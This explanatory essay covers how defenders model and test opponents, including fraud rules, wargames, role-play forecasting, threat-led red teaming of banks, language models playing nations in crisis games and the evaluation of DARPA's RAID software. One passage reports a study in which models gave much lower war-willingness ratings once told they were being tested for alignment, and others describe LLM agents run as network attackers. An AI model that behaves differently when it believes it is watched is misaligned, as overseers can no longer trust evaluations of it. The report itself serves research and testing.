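In Dalvi and colleagues' model, a spammer stops when a disguise costs more than it earns, which suggests building rules around things that are expensive to change. Suppose a gang makes £300 from each theft. It can get around a rule about the size of payments at no cost, and a rule about phones by buying another phone for £80. But if a rule identifies money mules' accounts once they have been used, the gang needs a new account for every theft, and if each costs £400 to arrange, the theft is unprofitable. The gang could still spread the cost by using each account twice before the bank notices, so the rule also has to work quickly.

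Lunghi and colleagues make a similar distinction for stolen cards. A thief can choose the amount of a payment but cannot easily change the card's payment history, or even see it. Rules based on a customer's history are therefore hard to get around, but they work badly for new customers, who have none. These rules can also push thieves towards methods that are still easy, as the better lock pushed the museum thief towards the van.

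### Keeping the rules secret

Security specialists generally assume that an attacker will sooner or later learn how a system works. Lunghi and colleagues accept this only in part for card fraud. They assume that thieves know what kinds of information a detector uses but not its exact weights, which keep changing and would be hard to steal often enough to be useful. This secrecy slows thieves down, because they have to use up cards to find out what the bank will accept.

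British commanders had the foil strips ready more than a year before Hamburg but held them back, partly because they feared that Germany would copy them for use against British radar. The strips surprised the Germans when they were used, but until then bomber crews flew without their protection. A defender makes the same kind of trade by not acting on what a good detection method finds in order to keep the method hidden.

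Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Lum and Isaac could test PredPol's algorithm because the company, unlike most of its competitors, had published it. A customer whose account a bank freezes cannot easily challenge a rule that the bank will not describe, and a bank whose own staff do not know the rules may repeat an error for months. Defenders can often publish what information they use, how accurate their alerts are and how to appeal, while keeping the exact thresholds secret. If they choose at random, as at the harbour, they can also publish the odds and keep only the night's draw secret.

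## Simulating the opponent in wargames, red teams and games

A defender who waits to see how the real opponent reacts may find out too late. The staff at the river asks one of its officers to play the enemy commander, so that it can learn before its attack whether the enemy can shell the only road to the southern crossing. This is a small *wargame*, a simulated conflict in which people or programs make each side's decisions. A *red team* plays the opponent to test a plan or a defence, and an *opposing force* plays the enemy in a training exercise.

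| Form | Who plays the opponent | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff wargame | Usually the staff's intelligence officer | Takes hours and needs little more than a map | The officer shares the staff's assumptions |
| Opposing force | A unit trained for the job | Soldiers face people who are trying to beat them | Costs a lot, and may not fight as the likely enemy would |
| Red team | Specialists from inside or outside the organisation | Attacks the real defences | Has limited time and must obey the law |
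| Computer-generated force | A program that follows rules or learns | Can repeat a battle thousands of times | Does only what its rules or training allow |
| Video-game opponent | A program | Keeps the player interested | Need not resemble any real enemy |

### Action, reaction and counteraction

Army staffs test a plan by talking through it in turns. For a river crossing, for example, the operations officer might say that engineers will start on the southern bridge at two in the morning. The intelligence officer, playing the enemy, replies that drones will spot them within minutes and artillery will follow. The operations officer adds a smoke screen and a strike on the guns, and somebody points out that both need ammunition the battalion has not yet moved. The staff records the moves in a table with time along the top and each kind of unit down the side. One wrong guess about the artillery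 can make much of the table wrong, because later moves depend on it.

CADET did most of this work by rule. A person entered between two and 20 main tasks, and in about 20 seconds the program expanded them into up to 500 detailed actions, including the enemy's likely reactions and the replies to them. In the blind test, officers graded plans by CADET and by human staffs for the same five brigade attacks. Both sets averaged a little below 5, the grade for typical quality at the time. A human staff spent about 16 person-hours on a plan, while a person using CADET spent about 0.4.

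Kott and Ownby admitted that CADET's foresight was largely an illusion, so the time it saved is the more useful result. A staff that gets its detailed plan 15 hours sooner can spend some of those hours trying out several enemy plans, which CADET could not do by itself.

### Predicting an opponent by playing the part

New Zealand split its state electricity generator into three companies in 1999. Contact Energy, a competitor, had its executives play the rival managers in trading simulations, but they ignored the results because these conflicted so strongly with their beliefs. The executives then tried game theory, which did not help, and the market later behaved as the role-play had forecast. Green (2002) tells this story in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* to introduce a test of role-playing and game theory.

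Armstrong's *Role Playing* (2001) explains why acting out a negotiation might help to forecast it. An expert has to work out one side's offer, the other side's reaction, the answer to that reaction and so on, while people playing the two sides produce the whole sequence by responding to each other. Armstrong recommends that players read about their role before they read the description of the situation, which should be about a page long, and that a forecaster run about ten sessions using two different descriptions. If four sessions out of five end in a strike, the forecast is an 80% chance of a strike.

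Green gave game theorists and students disguised descriptions of real conflicts and a list of possible outcomes. Some students used their own judgement to forecast the outcome, and others acted the conflict out. Over six conflicts, 37% of the game theorists' forecasts were right, compared with 28% of the students' judgements and 64% of the role-plays. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) later dropped one conflict in which the parties did not interact and added three of kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast.

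| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American footballers demand a share of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers argue over investing in a new steel plant | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
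| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role-play forecasts were more accurate than the game theorists' forecasts in all eight conflicts. The most common role-play outcome was right in seven of them, while the game theorists' most common forecast was right in three. More experienced game theorists did no better than less experienced ones.

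The experiment tested game theorists more than game theory, since nothing suggests that they built formal models and about 70% of their forecasts took less than 40 minutes. Green accepts this, and also that eight conflicts is a small sample. Armstrong warns that researchers may pick past conflicts because the outcomes were surprising, which would make experts look bad. Green partly answers this warning with the finding that role-play had about the same advantage in the conflicts game theorists found easy as in those they found hard. The lists of outcomes for six of the eight conflicts were also drawn up after the conflicts had ended, whereas a real forecaster has no list that is sure to contain the right answer.

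Armstrong's *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002) argues that the biases in the design of Green's first study favoured game theory, so the true advantage of role-play is probably larger. But Armstrong is an advocate of role-play, and in 2005 Green knew of no comparison by anybody except the two of them. Most of the conflicts studied were open negotiations, so the results show much less about an enemy who hides and deceives.

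Imagining oneself in the opponent's position seems to help little in predicting their decisions. In *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009), 27 naval postgraduates who tried this predicted decisions correctly 31% of the time and 103 less experienced students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups who acted out the roles were right 60% of the time. The U.S. Army's advice to look at the situation from the enemy commander's position may therefore work better if somebody plays that commander against colleagues who respond.

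### Opposing forces and umpires

At the National Training Center in the California desert, visiting American brigades fight a resident regiment, the 11th Armored Cavalry, using lasers instead of bullets. The regiment is hard to beat because it knows the ground and fights there many times a year. Visiting brigades can make their worst mistakes without getting soldiers killed. But a brigade may also learn how to beat this regiment in this desert, and those lessons may not carry over to fighting a foreign army in a forest.

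A skilled opposing player can embarrass a wargame's organisers. In Millennium Challenge, a 2002 American exercise that cost about $250 million, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle to avoid interception and sank 16 simulated warships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what the enemy could do, and Van Riper gave up the command in protest. They had a reason to continue, because thousands of troops were waiting to practise other tasks. But after refloating the ships and restricting the enemy, their side's eventual victory was poor evidence that its plans would work.

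Umpires also influence the result in less dramatic ways. In the 1820s, umpires of the Prussian wargame Kriegsspiel decided the effect of each move with tables and dice. By the 1870s many relied on their own judgement, because the rules were too slow. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) compared these methods with AI umpires, using 378 players' actions from nine games and keeping the dice rolls fixed. When an AI that could only adjust the rulebook's odds ruled on the same actions again, 3% to 6% of the outcomes changed. For an AI that set the odds itself, 14% to 16% changed.

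The totals can hide such changes. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful actions changed by only eight. One published conclusion from these games rested on 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed whenever Epstein reran an AI umpire. Epstein measured whether the umpires were consistent, not whether they were right, and an umpire who always underestimates the enemy's artillery would be perfectly consistent but wrong.

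### Threat-led tests of banks

Computer-security specialists took the red team from the military. In an ordinary *penetration test*, testers look for any weakness in a system. A *threat-led* test starts with an opponent model. Specialists find out which groups are likely to attack a particular bank and how they work, and the testers copy their methods. The Bank of England introduced such tests in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a common method, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms selected by supervisors to undergo these tests, normally at least every three years.

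Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test. An intelligence firm describes the likely attackers and writes scenarios based on them. For at least 12 weeks, the red team attacks the bank's live systems and tries to reach agreed targets, such as the ability to release a payment. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can help it past the obstacle, so that the test also shows what an intruder could do further in. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank has to plan how to fix the weaknesses.

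Because the test is secret, the defenders have no reason to be unusually alert, so it tests people as well as machines. But testers will not threaten or bribe an employee, as a real attacker might, and a patient intruder may take much longer than 12 weeks. The scenarios also depend on what is known about past attacks. Breaking into a bank's systems does not show whether its staff would notice a customer sending savings to a romance scammer. A bank could test that in the same way, with people playing the scammer, the victim and the money mule.

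AI may make such tests cheaper. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents in two exercises in which an attacker moves from one machine to others on the network. They compared agents that worked freely, wrote their own plan or followed an expert's plan. If experts base the plan on a known group, the agent imitates that group, whereas an agent that works freely can show only that an attack is possible.

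### Readable, realistic or strong

Video-game designers want an opponent that players can beat, and that varies enough to be worth fighting again. They also want players to be able to see what it is about to do and understand why they were hit. A sniper that never misses and gives no warning is easy to program but miserable to play against. Pilot trainers want a simulated enemy with the real enemy's habits, including the dull ones. Testers want the strongest opponent possible, even if no real opponent fights that way, because it will find weaknesses that a more typical one would miss.

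F.E.A.R., a shooting game from 2005, made its soldiers interesting by letting them plan, as the guard in the earlier example did. Each action in the game has conditions and effects. A soldier who wants to shoot the player but has an empty gun works backwards from shooting, which needs a loaded gun, to reloading, which provides one. If the player holds a door shut, the soldier's plan fails and the program makes another, such as kicking the door or diving through a window.

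The soldiers often seemed to be surrounding the player, but Jeff Orkin, one of the game's programmers, explained that they had not been programmed to do this. When a soldier's cover was no longer safe, he ran to another safe place, and his route sometimes brought him out beside the player. The soldiers also shouted to one another, which made their moves sound coordinated. CADET gave its judges a similar illusion of foresight, which was a shortcoming in a battle planner, but a game succeeds if the player enjoys the illusion.

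Pilots who repeatedly face the same simulated enemy learn its habits. Researchers at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre have therefore used *dynamic scripting* to create enemy aircraft whose behaviour changes. The program has a list of rules, such as "turn away when a missile is launched", each with a weight. Before a fight it draws several rules at random, and rules with higher weights are more likely to be drawn. After a win it raises the weights of the rules it used, and after a loss it lowers them. If ten rules each have a weight of 100, each has a 10% chance of being drawn first. If one rule's weight rises to 200 and the others fall to keep the total the same, its chance becomes 20%.

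When the program wins too often, designers can keep the fights close by barring the rules with the highest weights. They also have to limit the rules to things the real enemy might do, or the program may learn tricks that work only against trainees. According to *IFPV* (2026), military simulations with hand-written rules are easy to check and repeat but struggle with an intelligent opponent who does something the rules do not cover.

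Simulated opponents can also test a defence before anybody builds it. Drew and Heinen (2022), in *Testing Deception with a Commercial Tool Simulating Cyberspace*, found that decoys and bait could be effective in a simulated attack on a small network. This agrees with the Tularosa experiment, which used human participants. But Drew and Heinen had to assign a cost and a benefit to each move, and a real intruder may value the moves differently.

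### Language models as states and commanders

Language models can play an opponent who negotiates, bluffs and issues statements. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT 4.0, by then an old model, play Russia against 15 officers from 12 NATO countries. The game began with a Russian drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coastguard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged footage of the boarding. The allies split over whether to continue.

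The officers and four Russia specialists found this coherent but too rational. The AI never threatened to use nuclear weapons or reacted out of proportion, and it increased the pressure step by step almost regardless of what NATO did. It also offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. Wolfe traces the caution partly to the instructions, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not Vladimir Putin's temperament. Describing his temperament would bring the AI closer to the specialists' picture of Putin, but the AI would also convincingly reproduce any errors in that picture.

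In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three other models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, and played much more aggressively. In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or preparations. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

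The models forecast one another well until the situation changed. On an escalation scale that ran up to 1,000, Claude's forecasts in games without a deadline were off by an average of 85 points. GPT-5.2 played with restraint in those games and lost all four. In games with a deadline it won six of eight, often by striking late at rivals who had come to expect restraint. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the change. GPT-5.2 also misread Claude, which often went further than it had announced. Claude described this as deliberate in its notes, but GPT-5.2 attributed it to poor self-control. Payne calls this projection, and it closely resembles mirror imaging.

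These games have drawn two criticisms. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), an American security website, objects that games between AI models reveal little about nuclear conflicts that people would run. In a second article there, replying to Payne, researchers ran games without set goals or a menu of moves and suggested that escalation comes from a game's objectives rather than the model. They ran each of three cases only a few times and changed two things at once, so they could not tell which mattered. But their explanation would also fit Wolfe's cautious Russia, whose instructions penalised escalation.

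Adding one sentence to a model's instructions can change how it plays. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the instructions began by telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, and every model's rating dropped. The chance of winning had the most influence on 17 of the models without that sentence, while civilian deaths had the most influence on 12 when it was included. Staff who use a model to play an enemy leader therefore have to consider whether it is treating the game as a test of its own values.

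Comparisons between AI models and people have given mixed results. In a game about Taiwan described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the human players raised the stakes while the AI played defensively. Payne cites an earlier experiment on a crisis between America and China in which the models were more aggressive than national-security experts. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reviews a test in which the small model Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when they played the United States.

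*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with business students in four crisis games. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time. The format put the models at a disadvantage because they had to choose their moves for both rounds in a single answer, while the students discussed the results of the first round before the second. Business students are also poor substitutes for governments. The models' explanations mostly concerned stability and cooperation, and seldom how to beat a rival.

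A language model can already act as an opponent that keeps a staff busy and raises problems it had not considered. The evidence does not support using one to forecast what a particular government would do, because the model's behaviour can change so much with the choice of model and the wording of the instructions. Models released since these studies may play better, but that does not necessarily mean they behave more like the government they represent.

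### Kallisti and DISCORD

DARPA's *Kallisti* (2025), a call for proposals, asks for software that can model a particular adversary. This "algorithmic theory of mind" would cover what the adversary believes about the situation, how it weighs risks and rewards, and what strategies it uses to get what it wants. According to Keller's *Wanted* (2025), the aim is to help officials choose how to deter or encourage an adversary's actions. Adversarial risk analysis puts probabilities on much the same beliefs, preferences and strategies.

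Kallisti has three stages, of 12, 6 and 12 months, and a team must meet the targets of one stage before starting the next. The call for proposals closed in April 2025, so the work cannot finish before October 2027. RAID, which DARPA tested against human staffs in simulated battles, modelled fighters in a city, who produce new evidence every minute. National crises are rare, so Kallisti's teams will have far fewer past cases to learn from.

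According to a Cleat listing, DARPA called for proposals for another programme, DISCORD, in May 2026. G2Xchange's *Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD)* describes a 24-month effort to give commanders a range of strategies that adversaries cannot easily predict. The programme is part of Ender's Foundry, a US Department of War project to speed up simulation with AI. While Kallisti is meant to help American officials predict what adversaries will do, DISCORD is meant to make American commanders harder to predict for adversaries who have similar software.

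## Testing whether a model of the opponent is right

Before officials rely on software of the kind DARPA wants from Kallisti, somebody has to check whether its predictions come true. This is hard because people often learn the truth about an opponent late or never. Soldiers can usually see what a shell has destroyed, but Kott and colleagues note that damage from a network attack may stay hidden and can take months of forensic work to establish. Even after a physical battle, an army seldom knows where each enemy squad was at a given minute. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, wanted to test software on real battles but found very few with good enough records of the enemy.

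A correct warning can also prevent the event it predicted. If the staff at the river expects a northern attack and moves its reserve north, the enemy may see this and call off the attack, and the prediction will look like a false alarm. In the spring of 1973, Israel put its forces on alert in case Egypt attacked. No attack came, either because the alert had deterred Egypt or because Egypt was not yet ready.

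The result also depends on who plays the opponent. A program that spots nine out of ten feints by a bored trainee may spot only two out of ten by an officer who has planned deceptions for years.

### How DARPA tested RAID

DARPA's RAID programme (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making) ran from 2004 to 2008. It aimed to tell a commander during an urban battle where insurgents were, what they would do next and how they might be deceiving him. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes its two modules.

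The adversarial reasoning module predicted the enemy's most likely and most dangerous actions. One part of it estimated each enemy team's mood and goals from its behaviour so far. Another part predicted movements with *Linguistic Geometry*, a way of solving games by constructing a few promising lines of play instead of searching through all of them. Ownby and Kott calculated that the number of possibilities in a full search would have about 10,700 digits. RAID took two minutes on average to produce a new prediction.

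The deception reasoning module looked for feints, decoys and hidden units, and passed its guesses about unseen enemies to the other module. Its methods included comparing what the enemy would give up to carry out a deception with what it would gain if the deception worked. It also used a version of McEneaney and Singh's deception-robust approach.

DARPA ran the first two experiments in 2005. Each game simulated a fight of about two hours over one square kilometre of a city. The friendly side had five armoured vehicles and 18 teams of four soldiers, and its missions included defending buildings and rescuing hostages. The enemy had 20 teams of three fighters. Five experienced wargamers, called the *red cell*, controlled the enemy and could use any tactics they liked.

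The same commander played each mission twice, once with RAID and once with a staff of two intelligence and two operations experts. The two games were several days apart and their order varied, so that practice from the first game would not always favour RAID. Nobody told the red cell whether it was facing the staff or the software, and its members said afterwards that they could not tell.

Some of the rules were artificial. Both sides could always see the position, strength and movement of every unit, so the deception module looked only for feints. The game stopped every 15 minutes for new predictions covering the next half hour. Commanders using RAID had to follow its general recommendations.

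| Measure | With RAID | With the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the nine pairs of the second experiment | 75.5 | 72.3 |
| Feints recognised, out of nine | 4 | 3 |
| Average error in predicting where enemy teams would be | About half the staff's | About twice RAID's |
| Recognising demoralised enemy teams | 10 to 15 minutes sooner | Mostly the same teams, but later |

The score combined mission progress with losses on both sides and harm to civilians. Across the two experiments, RAID scored higher in 11 of 18 pairs.

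### What the first results prove

Ownby and Kott claim "statistically significant evidence" that RAID's predictions were as accurate and effective as the staff's, and on average more effective. The scores do not show that RAID was better. A fair coin tossed 18 times has a 24% chance of landing heads at least 11 times. Ownby and Kott report a statistical significance of 81% for the difference of 3.2 points, which corresponds to a *p* of about 0.19, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

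The scores varied by about 10 points. If this is the spread of the differences within pairs, which would fit the 81%, RAID's true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 points worse to 11 points better than the staff's. The scores therefore support the weaker claim that a commander with RAID does not do much worse than one with four experts. That would still be useful, because commanders at this level do not normally have a staff during a battle. It was also close to what DARPA had asked for, since RAID only had to match the staff to pass the first phase.

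The rule about following RAID's recommendations stopped a good commander from rescuing bad advice, so the scores reflect RAID more than the commander. But they don't measure RAID's predictions alone, because RAID also recommended friendly moves, and a side can win with a well-timed plan even if its picture of the enemy is poor. The commanders said that RAID had helped them with timing and coordination as well as with predictions. The rule also prevented the experiments from showing whether commanders would choose to trust the software.

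The error in predicted positions is better evidence that RAID could anticipate the enemy, because it does not depend on what the commander did next. In some games RAID predicted the positions of 19 of the 20 enemy teams to within one building. But it knew exactly where all of them had started, and a computer has an advantage in keeping track of 20 visible teams. Staff and players made the same point in interviews, saying that RAID forgot nothing and was not distracted by single events.

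The evidence on deception and mood is thin. Ownby and Kott accept that four feints against three is not a statistically significant difference, and RAID missed more than half of the nine feints. They also do not count false alerts, which matters because a program that called every movement a feint would have found all nine. For mood, the organisers had told some enemy teams which emotions to act out. In one game RAID labelled a team on the flank "cowardly", the commander left that flank exposed, and the team never attacked. This shows that RAID could recognise how wargamers portray fear, which may differ from how frightened insurgents behave.

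### Finding an enemy who hides

In later experiments, the friendly side no longer had perfect information. According to Kott and Milks, it began each game knowing the positions of only about 20% of the enemy, then received the kind of partial and sometimes mistaken reports that real soldiers and sensors would provide. The researchers divided the games at random between commanders with RAID and commanders with a staff of four.

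They adapted a measure that artillery officers use for the precision of a weapon. They drew a circle around each place where the software or the staff thought there was an enemy team, then enlarged all the circles equally until half of the teams' real positions were inside them. The error was the radius of the circles at that point.

| | RAID | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Error that 60% of estimates did not exceed | 76 metres | 115 metres |
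| Estimates with an error of 50 metres or less | 33.9% | 9.6% |

In a city, 40 metres can be the difference between watching the right building and the one next door. These results are also more relevant to war than the first ones, because the enemy was hiding. But they concern where the enemy was at the time, not whether RAID could predict the enemy's next move.

Kott and Milks point out that the measure also uses only the better half of each estimate, and that requiring the circles to contain 60% of the teams could lead to quite different conclusions. Suppose the software places ten of 20 teams within 40 metres and misses the other ten by a kilometre, while the staff places all 20 within 100 metres. By this measure, the software's error is 40 metres and the staff's is 100, but most commanders would prefer the staff's map. The measure as they describe it also doesn't penalise extra guesses,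 so somebody who marked every building in the city would get an excellent score.

The staff also updated their estimates by hand, about every 15 minutes, whereas the computer logged RAID's estimate every minute. Part of the staff's error may come from comparing an old estimate with the enemy's new position.

### Experts as the standard of comparison

Kott and Milks use these experiments to argue that testers should compare software with human experts, and not only with the truth. The obvious test is to set a maximum error and see how often the software stays below it. But the error depends on how good the scouts' reports are and how cunning the enemy is, as well as on the software. Kott and Milks therefore propose the condition

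P(|S − S′| < |S − S″|) > θ

where S is the true situation, S′ the software's estimate and S″ the estimate by experts who received the same reports. The condition says that the software has to be closer to the truth than the experts with a probability above θ, a minimum that the testers choose.

The invented figures below show how the two tests can disagree.

| Opponent | Software's error | Experts' error | Software within 100 metres? | Software closer than the experts? |
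|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 60 metres | 90 metres | Yes | Yes |
| Cunning | 180 metres | 210 metres | No | Yes |
| Cunning, and familiar with the software | 230 metres | 200 metres | No | No |

Comparing the software with experts gives the same result for both of the first two opponents, but the maximum-error test does not. Kott and Milks show that if the software's estimates are never far from the experts', the difference between the software's error and the experts' error stays roughly constant whoever the deceiver is.

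Even under that assumption, with the two estimates never more than 40 metres apart, either can be the better one, by at most 40 metres. The third row meets the assumption and still reverses the result. An enemy who fed the program misleading patterns, as Kott and Ownby feared, could also make the assumption false.

Matching the experts may also be a low standard. Kott (2008), in *DARPA's Raiding the (Enemy's) Mind*, quotes Colonel Joe Moore, who commanded the opposing force at the National Training Center, as saying that visiting units could rarely predict its positions or intentions. Software that only matches such units may be just as wrong. Testers can guard against this by reporting the size of the software's and the experts' errors as well as which was smaller, as Kott and Milks did.

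Comparing RAID with a human staff is still useful where nobody knows how hard the problem is. Without a staff's results for comparison, a commander could not have said whether missing the enemy by 76 metres was good. The comparison has to be fair, though. RAID could use only machine-readable data, while a staff on a real battlefield would also listen to radio conversations and talk to scouts.

### What became of RAID

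In August 2007 the army tried RAID with real soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey. A company commander used it in a command vehicle, and the battalion staff used it at headquarters. Kott mentions encouraging feedback but gives no figures for accuracy. The forecasts he describes were for ten minutes to two hours ahead, although the goal for the last phase had been at least five hours.

The army planned to build RAID into DCGS-A, its main system for handling intelligence. In November 2007 it also gave Stilman Advanced Strategies, the company behind Linguistic Geometry, a two-year contract to link RAID to the system that shows commanders where their units are, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Stilman to apply DARPA RAID technology to Army FBCB2 battle-management program* (2007).

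The surviving version, LG-RAID, simulates how both sides might fight a planned mission. Stevens, Eifert and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Training Effectiveness of Lightweight Game-based Constructive Simulation*, report that after more than ten years it was still a research effort and not yet an army "program of record" (an established purchase). They gave nine recent graduates of the army's course for captains five hours to plan an attack in a city, some of them using LG-RAID. An instructor who did not know which officers had used it gave the LG-RAID plans an average of 4.93 out of 7 and the other plans 4.89.

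Stevens and colleagues, two of whom worked for Stilman Advanced Strategies, conclude that LG-RAID shows promise because its users did as well as the others with little training and about 20% less planning time. But the test was so small that the true difference could have been more than a point either way. Like the first RAID experiments, it mainly shows that the researchers did not find a large difference.

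The army still uses LG-RAID for planning. In March 2026, soldiers at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington trained others to use it, according to DVIDS's *Multi-Domain Command-Pacific LG-RAID Training* (2026). But there is no published evidence that it predicted a real enemy's actions better than a staff did.

### Measures in other fields

Intelligence agencies make enough forecasts to check their *calibration*, meaning whether events that analysts rate as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were well calibrated and good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers.

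An agency can be well calibrated without giving useful warnings. If it gives each of 1,000 possible attacks a 1% chance and ten happen, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish those ten from the rest. Calibration matters most when software acts on its own forecasts, because a 90% confidence threshold gives little protection if forecasts made with 90% confidence come true half the time. *Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026) describes military systems that act as soon as their confidence reaches a set threshold, and warns that they are open to deception and blind to rare surprises.

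Comparing agencies with other forecasters is difficult because intelligence reports often express probability in words. Stastny and Lehner (2018) asked five analysts to read American intelligence reports and estimate the probabilities they implied. A prediction market, in which intelligence staff bet on the same questions, was more accurate than these estimates. Mandel (2019) replied that the five readers' estimates closely followed their own opinions, so they may not have reflected what the reports meant.

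Fraud teams have to avoid testing a detector on criminals whose payments were in its training data. Suppose a gang made 200 payments in one afternoon, and the bank sets aside a random fifth of all its payments for the test. About 160 of the gang's payments will be in the training data and 40 in the test, so the detector will score well by catching a gang it was trained on. *Out-of-time testing* uses later payments for the test. The bank might train the detector on payments from January to June and test it on payments from August, leaving out July because many of the verdicts on that month's payments would not have arrived in time. Like the Coinbase test, this replays old payments, so only a live trial can show how thieves would react to the new detector.

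Network defenders can *emulate* a known group's attack, as in the threat-led tests of banks, and count how many of its steps they detect. A hospital that detects 18 of 20 steps may still lose its data if it misses the theft of a password and the deletion of the backups. The count also doesn't measure how well the defenders predict an intruder's next step. To test that, they could stop the exercise after each step, write down what they expect next and compare it with what the testers do.

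In games, the simplest measure is the win rate, but it depends on the opponents, as Johanson and colleagues' poker strategies showed. A stricter measure is *exploitability*, which is how much worse a strategy does than equilibrium play against an opponent who knows the strategy and chooses the best response. At the harbour, the equilibrium 71% schedule loses £2.9 million to such an attacker and tossing a coin loses £5 million, so the exploitability of the coin toss is £2.1 million.

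A program can have an excellent win rate and still be very exploitable. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, although it was not a good player in general.

RAID was never tested this way. The red cell did not know when it was playing against software, which made the comparison with the staff fair but gave the red cell no reason to look for the software's weaknesses, as a real enemy would. Outside games, nobody can calculate exploitability exactly, because nobody knows every possible move and its value to each side. Testers can estimate it roughly by giving a red team the system for a few weeks and measuring how much worse the system then performs. Low exploitability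 does not mean that a system predicts well. For example, a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal odds cannot be exploited but makes no prediction about the opponent.

### A checklist for claims of prediction

1. What does the system predict, and how far ahead? Finding a hidden enemy is a different skill from predicting its next move.
2. How did the testers learn the truth, and did they learn it for the cases in which somebody acted on the prediction?
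3. Who played the opponent? Were they skilled, and did they have time to study the system and adapt to it?
4. Did the people or programs it was compared with have the same information and enough time, and were they any good?
5. How many false alarms did it raise, and how common were real attacks in the test compared with ordinary life?
6. Did all the test cases come from after the period it learned from?
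7. Could the result be luck? If the claim is that the system is "as good as" experts, how large a difference could the test have missed?
8. Has anybody repeated the test who did not build, sell or fund the system?
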